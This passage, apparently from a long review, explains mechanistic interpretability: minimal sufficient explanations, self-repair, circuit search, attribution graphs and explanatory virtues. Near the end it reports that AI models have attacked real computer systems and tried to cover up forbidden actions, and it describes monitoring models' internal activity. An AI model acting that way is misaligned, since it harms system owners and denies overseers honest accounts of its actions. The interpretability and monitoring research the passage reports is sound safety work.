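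They tested this idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on each model's verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until the signal becomes weak enough, and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line from the start:

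contribution = own + γλ, with γ below zero.

Of 81 later parts of the models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, but the results are hard to reconcile with a sudden switch. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

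Self-repair probably has more than one source. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides it into separate contributions in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. Removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Increased support from other components contributed 0.51 of this, and the rest came from heads that normally suppress copying and from a rescaling step at the end of the model. These figures don't show whether the supporting components switched on after the removal or had already been offsetting the removed heads.

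Either way, self-repair doesn't give us another cause like our applicant's guarantor. A dormant backup didn't contribute to the output, so we should mention it only if somebody asks what would happen if another part failed. A counterweight was active, but it worked against the signal that produced the output.

### Searches that choose among equals

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how much a circuit changes when they repeat the search. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears, other words follow, and the model has to write "D" after seeing "A B C" again. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. For each model and kind of input, they searched three times with fresh examples, which produced 75 circuits. The search program removed a connection whenever doing so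 changed the output by less than a set amount.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band shared only 38.5 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits for different bands shared 36.6 per cent. Someone who ran one search for rare words and one for common words might have concluded that the model copies them by different mechanisms, although two searches with the same kind of word differed almost as much.

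Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found for only one band helped that band in particular. These connections rarely reappeared in repeated searches. Adding them to the connections common to all bands improved accuracy on their own band, but it improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a class of circuits that do the same job. As a check, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

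Even if a search always returns the same circuit, that circuit may not be unique. For example, if we always delete the guarantor first, we will always report our applicant's finances.

### The Lion King neurons

In 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a demonstration with the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

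This shows that the group matters, but a smaller or different group might have had the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated both possibilities in three smaller models. Each question took two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote twenty of these questions and kept the ten or eleven that each model could answer with some confidence.

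For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and patched them with their activity on a question about the first step alone. In this example, that question asked for the name of the film's main character. The answer counted as flipped if the model scored "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that all twelve neurons together flip | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
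| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset over all questions: range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Flipped answers with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, each of two non-overlapping parts of it could flip the answer on its own.

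Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, which Yavuz measured by how far the right answer's logit exceeded the alternative's. They occurred for 13 of 15 answers when this margin was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. Arithmetic may explain much of this, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. If each neuron takes 1 off the margin, reversing a margin of 3 takes four neurons, and twelve neurons contain three separate groups of four. Reversing a margin of 7 takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of twelve must overlap. The number of alternatives therefore depends on how close the decision was as well as on how the model is organised. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

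We should also distinguish alternative ways of reaching an answer from alternative ways of changing it. A subset that flips the answer is closer to a contrastive set than to a sufficient set. Suppose a loan applicant is approved because she has a steady income and low debt, though she has no guarantor. Changing either her income or her debt would reverse the approval, so she has two contrastive sets with nothing in common, but only one minimal sufficient set, which contains both facts. Similarly, if two separate groups of neurons can each turn "Scar" into "Simba", there are two ways to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model had two independent ways of reaching it.

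Whether a group seems to matter can depend on how we remove it. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the question. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about any particular city.

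The neurons for the two-step questions were more specific. Their effects were similar when Yavuz rephrased a question, but much weaker on other questions. However, patching them with activity from an unrelated two-step question still typically reduced the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

This was a small study. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, because the 32B model was too large for the available hardware. The method for choosing the twelve neurons favoured those with strong individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz changed activity only at the last position in the prompt. The separate subsets passed the test on scores, but Yavuz didn't check whether they made the model write the alternative answer. For the Lion King question, Yavuz did check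 this for four subsets of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B. All four subsets produced "Simba", and they all contained the same two neurons.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have fewer alternative explanations. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four language models choose between people and inanimate causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should lead to a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" to a word like "storm". They found a circuit in each model that recovered at least 85 per cent of this preference.

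Replacing the activity on the 20 most important connections left less than 6 per cent of the preference in every model. No other group of 20 tested reduced the preference nearly as much. The best backup found in the rest of the model recovered less than 0.05 per cent of the preference after the whole circuit was removed, and less than 6 per cent when only the top 20 connections were removed.

This is good evidence that there was no compact backup, though Punzo and colleagues note that the models might still have redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that another method would find. A simpler possibility is that every route to the answer begins at one of the highest-scoring connections in the circuits, which carries the input into the first layer of neurons. Cutting that connection would disable all the routes, even if they are separate later on. A model can therefore have several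 minimal sufficient sets and still have no backup for a part they share.

### Four ways to report

We can report one minimal set, all of them, only the necessary parts (those in every set), or every part that belongs to at least one. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some explanation. For our applicant, the four reports look like this:

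| Report | Our applicant | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal set | Guarantor | Her finances were also enough |
| All minimal sets | Guarantor; or steady income with low debt | Which of them the program used |
| Necessary parts | None | Everything that contributed |
| Relevant parts | Guarantor, steady income, low debt | Which combinations were enough |

The choice makes no difference for an applicant with a steady income, low debt and no guarantor. She has only one minimal set, so all four reports list the same two facts.

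Reporting only one set gives whoever chooses it a lot of power. Suppose the model also approves anyone who has a steady income and lives in a favoured district, and our applicant lives there. She now has a third minimal set, steady income with her postcode. The bank could still say that the model approved her because of her guarantor. That explanation would be sufficient, minimal and as short as possible, but it would hide the model's use of postcodes. Huang and colleagues cite this kind of concern as a reason to ask about relevance. An auditor may need to know whether a sensitive feature can appear in any explanation, even if the bank's chosen explanation omits it.

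Reporting all the sets prevents this, but the list can be too long to read. The list also doesn't show which causes were active. For example, the original loan model and the rewritten program have the same minimal sets, although only the original uses her guarantor.

A feature is necessary if the output could change when we free that feature and hold all the others fixed, which is easy to check. But the necessary features together may not be enough to explain the output. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) gives an example with two minimal explanations, {w, c} and {w, s}. Only w is necessary, and w alone is not enough. The copying circuits had the same problem. In the largest model, the connections common to all five kinds of input recovered only 13.7 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues recovered at least 99 per cent in every model but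 the smallest by using the connections that appeared for most kinds of input.

The list of relevant parts includes our applicant's duplicate causes and, under the original rule, leaves out her postcode. Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition failed to make this distinction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) explains that irrelevant features can be left out because, if we hold any minimal sufficient set fixed, they can take any value without affecting the prediction. Relevance still depends on minimality. As *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points out, without that requirement the entire input would count as an explanation. Every feature would then be relevant, including the postcode.

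The list doesn't show how the facts combine. Our applicant would get the same three relevant facts whether the model required all three or accepted any one, so she couldn't tell from the list whether she needed her guarantor.

When there are two short sets, as in her case, it is best to give both. When there are too many to list, we can give one set, say that it is one of several, and list the necessary parts and the relevant parts. The reader then knows what was enough, what was needed and what else could have mattered.

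### Searching for the whole family

Sometimes we need every minimal explanation. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. An engineer who learns only about the power supply can replace it and still lose the server when both disks fail.

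They train a program to propose sets, using a checker that determines only whether each set is sufficient. Choosing the reward is difficult. Rewarding every sufficient set equally doesn't train the program to remove padding, while penalizing size trains it to propose the smallest set and ignore larger minimal ones. Judging each proposal separately can't solve this, because whether a set is padded or repeats another proposal depends on other sets.

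Tsui and colleagues therefore judge proposals in groups. When the checker accepts a set, we know that every larger set containing it is sufficient too. Each proposal earns credit for the sufficient sets that the group would no longer know about without it. Suppose the program makes four proposals about our applicant under the original rule:

| Proposal | Sufficient? | Sets it shows to be sufficient | Credit |
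|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | yes | 8 | 3 |
| Steady income, low debt | yes | 4 | 2 |
| Guarantor, postcode | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Steady income, postcode | no | 0 | 0 |

Together, the proposals account for all ten sufficient sets. Without the guarantor they would account for seven, and without steady income and low debt for eight. Dropping the guarantor with the postcode loses nothing, so that proposal earns no credit. Both minimal sets earn some, although one is twice the size of the other. (The actual method gives some sets more weight than others, so that larger minimal sets don't earn too little.)

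On logical formulas with an average of 18.1 minimal sets each, the trained program found an average of 12.1. A standard method with a size penalty found 1.3, and the best of the other methods found 4.3.

Tsui and colleagues also searched for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, which they divided into 476 components. They used ten subjects from a collection of exam questions and found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject. The circuits for a subject had few components in common. In one family of 14 circuits, only 7 of the 189 components involved appeared in every circuit. In two other families, the figures were 15 of 230 and 10 of 136. A report of only the necessary components, meaning those in every circuit, would have left out more than nine-tenths of the components in each of these families.

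We can't tell whether these families are complete, because nobody has a full list to compare them with. Tsui and colleagues also tested for redundancy by removing one component at a time, which can miss a redundant group. The circuits also transferred poorly to new questions, where their average score was 0.38, although each had to score above 0.8 on the prompts used in the search. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the model, and 0 means no better than replacing every component.

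## Tracing the computation from input to output

A list of components, even a complete one, doesn't explain how they produced the output. The loan network has two neurons and an output unit that approves if their activations add up to at least 1. If we raised that threshold to 2, the same parts would be active for our applicant, but she would now need both her finances and her guarantor for approval. The order of the steps also matters. The rewritten loan program checks income and debt first, so it never reads her guarantor field. A mechanistic account adds what each part does, when it acts, and how the effects combine.

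To trace a language model's computation from input to output, researchers first have to divide it into steps that a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) did this with attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took to produce one output token for one prompt.

### A replacement for the neurons

Neurons are the obvious building blocks, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to describe what they contributed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neuron layers. It has far more internal features than the model has neurons, and only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the model's running state at one layer. If a weighted sum of that state exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds to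 the imitated output of its own layer and every later one. Training minimises

error in imitating the neuron layers + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty works like a mild non-redundancy condition, because training discourages any feature that doesn't reduce the error enough to be worth its cost. It applies on average over a large body of text, though, so it doesn't guarantee that every active feature was needed on a particular prompt.

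The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. The corresponding figures for a small 18-layer research model were 10 million features, 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5 per cent.

Putting the transcoder in place of the neuron layers gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the easiest cases were left out.)

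A stand-in that gives a different answer from the model half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real output and the stand-in's. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections would guarantee it even if the features captured nothing.

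### Nodes, edges and errors

The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible output tokens and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. An error node contributes to later nodes, but nothing leads into it and nobody can interpret it. An edge from one feature to another has the value

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

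With attention frozen, the total input to each feature is simply the sum of the edges leading into it.

We can draw our applicant's approval in the same way, treating the two neurons as features. Income and debt each contribute 1 to the first neuron, the guarantor contributes 1 to the second, and each neuron contributes 1 to the output. The postcode contributes 0. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues turn the contributions into each node into shares that add up to 1, then multiply the shares along every path to the output and add up the paths. If the matrix A holds the shares, the influence of every node on every other is

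B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Each neuron has a share of ½ in the output. The guarantor therefore has an influence of 1 × ½ = 0.5, income and debt have ½ × ½ = 0.25 each, and the postcode has none.

The ranking leaves out the postcode and keeps the duplicate causes, because an edge measures what a part contributed in the actual run, whether or not the output would have been the same without it. But the shares would be the same if the threshold were 2, so they don't show whether she needed both routes. To find that out, we have to change something and check whether the output changes.

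Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning, which keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default setting typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one graph, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
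|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens, with pruned nodes counted as errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement, so about two-fifths of the influence in that graph started at error nodes, which represent unexplained computation.

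### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with "95", a minimal sufficient set of inputs would have to include both numbers, but knowing this doesn't explain how the model adds them. The attribution graph contains several parallel paths. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths approximate the sum, with features for numbers near 30 and near 59 leading to a feature for sums of about 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the paths together favour that answer.

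Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs something like the feature for the pair of endings, even though it looks like an unnecessary step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 directly, so that it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions in those two cases add up to the same total as in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers are involved. If the feature is over its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be over it for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Detecting a sum therefore takes at least two steps.

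Researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features and recording how later features changed. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit and left the paths for size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the division into paths better than it supports any exact account of what each path computes.

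The published diagram of this calculation is much simpler than the pruned graph. Each box stands for a group of features that the researchers grouped by hand because they played the same role on this prompt. The researchers also left out parts that the output needed but that a reader would take for granted, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. A minimal explanation would include those parts. They deliberately didn't measure whether the remaining parts were sufficient.

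The labels on the boxes can also be wrong. The researchers first thought the feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" was for sums ending in 5, based on examples of text that activated it. They caught the mistake because they could run every two-digit addition through the model and see exactly when the feature was active. No such check exists for a feature that seems to concern, say, harmful requests.

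### What the graphs miss

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably drew on that word because it followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, when asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B beside the correct date without showing how the model identified that date as correct.

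Error nodes can hide the computation too. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The trace also omits inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why it answered a question it should have declined, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

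Shortening the graph with a cross-layer transcoder can also hide part of how the model works. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer and cut the average path on this prompt from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter graph can't show. If the model really works that way, the repetition was part of the mechanism.

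The corrected replacement behaves only partly like the model. Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to calculate how much one feature influences another, compared this with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the model and the replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with each further layer. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

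### A circuit made of attention heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, published in November 2026, trace a computation in which attention does most of the work. Their prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. Complaints might be labelled "bar" and compliments "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence, and the model has to supply its label. Since the labels mean nothing in themselves, the model can only get the rule from the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, it does so roughly as follows:

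1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment) to the position of the label after it, which then holds both the class and the label.
2. Early heads register whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the later heads mostly attend to the first word of the prompt and copy no label.
3. At the end of the prompt, two heads do much of the work of encoding the class of the new sentence.
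4. About ninety "reader" heads attend to the positions whose class matches and copy the labels there.
5. Heads and neurons in the last six layers turn most of what the readers collected into scores for the possible answers.

Gao and Gao tested the first and fourth steps by separating the key at an earlier position, which determines how strongly an attention head attends there, from the value, which the head copies. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reversed the answer, and patching in only the values at the label positions in the readers' layers reproduced 86 per cent of the effect. When they instead replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, most of the effect passed through the keys. The label is therefore in the value, and the class is in the key. Using a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference, so nothing else about the sentence has much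 effect on the answer.

Gao and Gao measured each effect by the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 0.7 means the right label is about twice as likely. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74. Removing another group of 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call "brakes", raised it by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by only 0.22. The readers favour labels near the end of the prompt, and the brakes counteract whichever label came last. Without the brakes, the model is more confident on average but tends to pick the most recent label. A search that kept only the components that raise the margin would discard the brakes.

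Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads were enough by replacing the activity of all the other heads at the end of the prompt with their activity on similar prompts. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads. The intact model's margin was 0.55 when the labels were symbols such as "foo" and 1.14 when they were rare words such as "quil".

| Heads kept | Change in margin, symbols | Change in margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|
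| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

Gao and Gao say the circuit in the first row keeps about 60 per cent of the margin. The figure is 59 per cent for rare words but nearer half for symbols. They found the other 110 heads in later experiments that used meaningful words as labels, and the enlarged circuit does better than the intact model.

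The 189 heads outperform the model because the test removed the heads outside the circuit, many of which also lower performance. Wang and colleagues judged faithfulness by the size of the gap between circuit and model, in either direction. By that standard the smaller circuit is more faithful, with gaps of 0.28 and 0.47 against 0.89 and 1.26 for the larger one. The larger circuit contains enough to do the task, but it doesn't accurately account for the model's confidence, which depends partly on the heads left out.

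Both circuits also cover less of the computation than they seem to. Gao and Gao replaced activity only at the end of the prompt, so every head still ran normally at the earlier positions, where the model stores the classes and labels. They kept the late neuron layers too. The test therefore covers how the model retrieves a label, and the evidence for how it stores one comes from the swaps.

### Why the circuit isn't sparse

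Gao and Gao write that their account differs from the kind of circuit researchers usually hope for, which has a handful of parts that each matter. Removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, and removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. They explain that so many heads are involved because each has limited strength. No head added more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. In practice, when the new sentence changed class, 14 heads produced half of the resulting swing in the answer, and 46 produced 80 per cent.

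Unlike our applicant's duplicate causes, such as her guarantor, no reader would have been enough alone. The readers are more like the supporters of a candidate who wins an election by 60 votes to 40. No single supporter changed the result or could have secured it alone. Any 51 of the 60 supporters form a minimal sufficient set, which gives about 15 billion equally good explanations, each leaving out nine people who voted the same way as the rest. Requiring non-redundancy helps little here, and reporting the count is more informative.

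The heads aren't as interchangeable as voters, though. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, the margin with rare words fell by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse, so the removed heads must carry information that those three lack. Gao and Gao therefore describe the readers as a population, defined by the pattern of activity that its members read and write, and compare that pattern with random ones. They haven't tested for the weaker kind of minimality that Wang and colleagues required, in which each head becomes necessary once certain others are removed, so some of the heads may be irrelevant.

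An account of how the parts work together can be tested by building a model that follows it, which isn't possible with only a list of heads. Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand to carry out the steps they had described, and it retrieved the right labels without any training. They also trained small transformers on the task. These learned to store and retrieve labels, but didn't develop the check for repeated labels until the training data included prompts on which retrieving a label that occurred only once didn't help. This suggests a reason why the large models have the check, and pruning them wouldn't have revealed that reason.

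### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse models instead of looking for a small circuit in an ordinary model. Nearly all the weights in these sparse models are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find circuits for simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

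In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, one neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activation to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string. This is the same kind of lookup that Gao and Gao found, with a key and a value, but it needs one head instead of about ninety.

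The comparison isn't quite fair, because matching a quotation mark is easier than classifying a sentence. Still, it suggests that the size of a circuit depends on how a model was trained as well as on what it has to do. If so, an explanation of an ordinary model may be long because the model's computation is spread out, and a shorter one would misdescribe it. Sparse models also have drawbacks. They need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and the OpenAI team had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also explain the specially trained models rather than the ones people use, although the team reported early results on linking the two.

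### Where full accounts stand

Nobody has a complete account of how a large language model produces even one typical answer. Producing such an account is no longer the main goal of two leading teams. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly.

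Others have become more hopeful. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if we count positive and negative activations separately. This matters for attribution graphs because one made of the model's own neurons would need no replacement model and have no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried neurons in 2025 and found them much worse than transcoders on every measure, but better ways of interpreting neurons could change that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, thinks Cammarata's result is important but doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved. Even if we knew what each neuron responds to, we would still have to work out how thousands of them combine, which was the hard part for Gao and Gao even when they could name the heads.

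Anthropic's own team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by decomposing it into parts and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can't rely on reading it. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances drove its decision. An answer to either question can be much shorter than an attribution graph.

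Some newer work translates a model's internal activity directly into text. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one network writes a description of a pattern of activity and a second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for closer matches. A good description shows what the model was representing at that moment, but not which earlier steps led to that representation or whether it affected the answer. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

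## Choosing between a minimal set and a full mechanistic account

Anyone who can run a model can log every multiplication and addition between the prompt and the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this log the straightforward explanation. It is true and complete, follows the causes step by step, and is a formal proof that the model gives this output for this input. They still think it is usually a bad explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

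They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. The log describes only the physical process, which we already know completely. Someone who asks for an explanation usually wants the algorithm.

A companion paper gives more detailed reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They then check the log against the list:

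| Virtue | What it requires | Does the log have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the data we have | yes |
| Precision | It rules out most other results | yes |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that could fail | yes |
| Causal mechanism | It runs from cause to effect without gaps | yes |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself | yes |
| Simplicity | It is short | no |
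| Fruitfulness | It predicts things we hadn't yet observed | no |
| Being hard to vary | No small change to it would do as well | no |
| Unification | It accounts for many cases together | no |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | no |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and the log has none of them. Two of these failures appear even in the tiny loan network. The log of our applicant's approval includes the weight of 1 on her guarantor field. Changing that weight to 1.1 would not have altered her result or anyone else's, so the log is easy to vary. It is also unfruitful, because using its weights to work out another applicant's result would just be running the model again.

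Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the idea of being hard to vary from the physicist David Deutsch and give it a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. This is close to the non-redundancy condition. If we can delete part of an explanation without making the data less probable, the deletion raises the score, so an explanation with a redundant part is never hard to vary.

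Which parts are redundant depends on the data. If the data are only our applicant's approval, the rule that the model approves everybody scores higher than one that mentions the guarantor, because it is simpler and just as accurate. But if the data include all sixteen possible forms, that rule is wrong about the six the model refuses. Because it allows no exceptions, it gives the data a probability of zero, as does a rule that approves only people with a guarantor. The formula therefore favours the whole loan rule when the data cover every form. When the data are a single output, the formula doesn't lead to a minimal sufficient set, because such a set must guarantee approval on forms outside the data.

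Simplicity is harder to define. A smallest sufficient set has the fewest parts, but this measure counts a whole attention head the same as a single weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of parts from the number of bits needed to write the explanation down and from the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of measure has practical effects on sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, represent a model's activity as a few active features. Researchers who trained them to minimise bits instead of the number of active features avoided the old problem of one feature splitting needlessly into several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for interpretability as an open question.

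### The dispute over detail

Philosophers of biology had a similar argument about nerve cells. In the 1950s, Hodgkin and Huxley modelled how a nerve impulse arises as channels in the cell's membrane open and close, but not how molecules make the channels do this. The philosopher Carl Craver concluded that the model was only a sketch of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, critics replied that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not make it worse.

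One of the encyclopedia's examples is smoking and lung cancer. Elliott Sober has argued that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain the disease more deeply than "smoking" does, and that the worst we can say of extra detail is that it explains too much. But smoking makes a difference to most cases, while any one carcinogen makes a difference to only some, so somebody who wants to prevent lung cancer needs to know about smoking.

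Craver denies that he ever held that more detail is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out. But if perhaps we should never give a complete explanation, it is unclear in what sense it is an ideal. In biology, the complete explanation is hypothetical, but for a neural network we have the log of its computation. If the log is the ideal, the only reason to give a shorter explanation is that our time and attention are limited.

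The stronger reply, that only details relevant to a contrast improve an explanation, comes from Craver and Kaplan (2020). To explain why the model approved our applicant rather than refusing her, we need only the details that separate the approval from a refusal. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, describe one of the problems that Kohár and Krickel found with this reply. Craver and Kaplan treat explanations as objective things in the world, but "approved rather than refused" is a way of representing an event, and so is the answer to it. Kohár and Krickel also propose a method for finding the relevant details:

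1. Find the mechanism that produced the actual result.
2. Find the mechanisms that would have produced the alternative.
3. Among those, pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between that one and the actual mechanism, keeping only those that all the mechanisms for the alternative share.

We can try this on the approval, holding the weights fixed. Both neurons had an activation of 1 for our applicant. The most similar refused applicant has no guarantor and just one fault in her finances, either an unsteady income or high debt. The guarantor stays on the list of differences, because no refused applicant has one. Steady income comes off, because the model refuses some people with steady incomes. But the neuron for income and debt has an activation of 0 in every refusal, so that difference stays. The explanation is then that our applicant had good enough finances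 and a guarantor, whereas refused applicants have neither.

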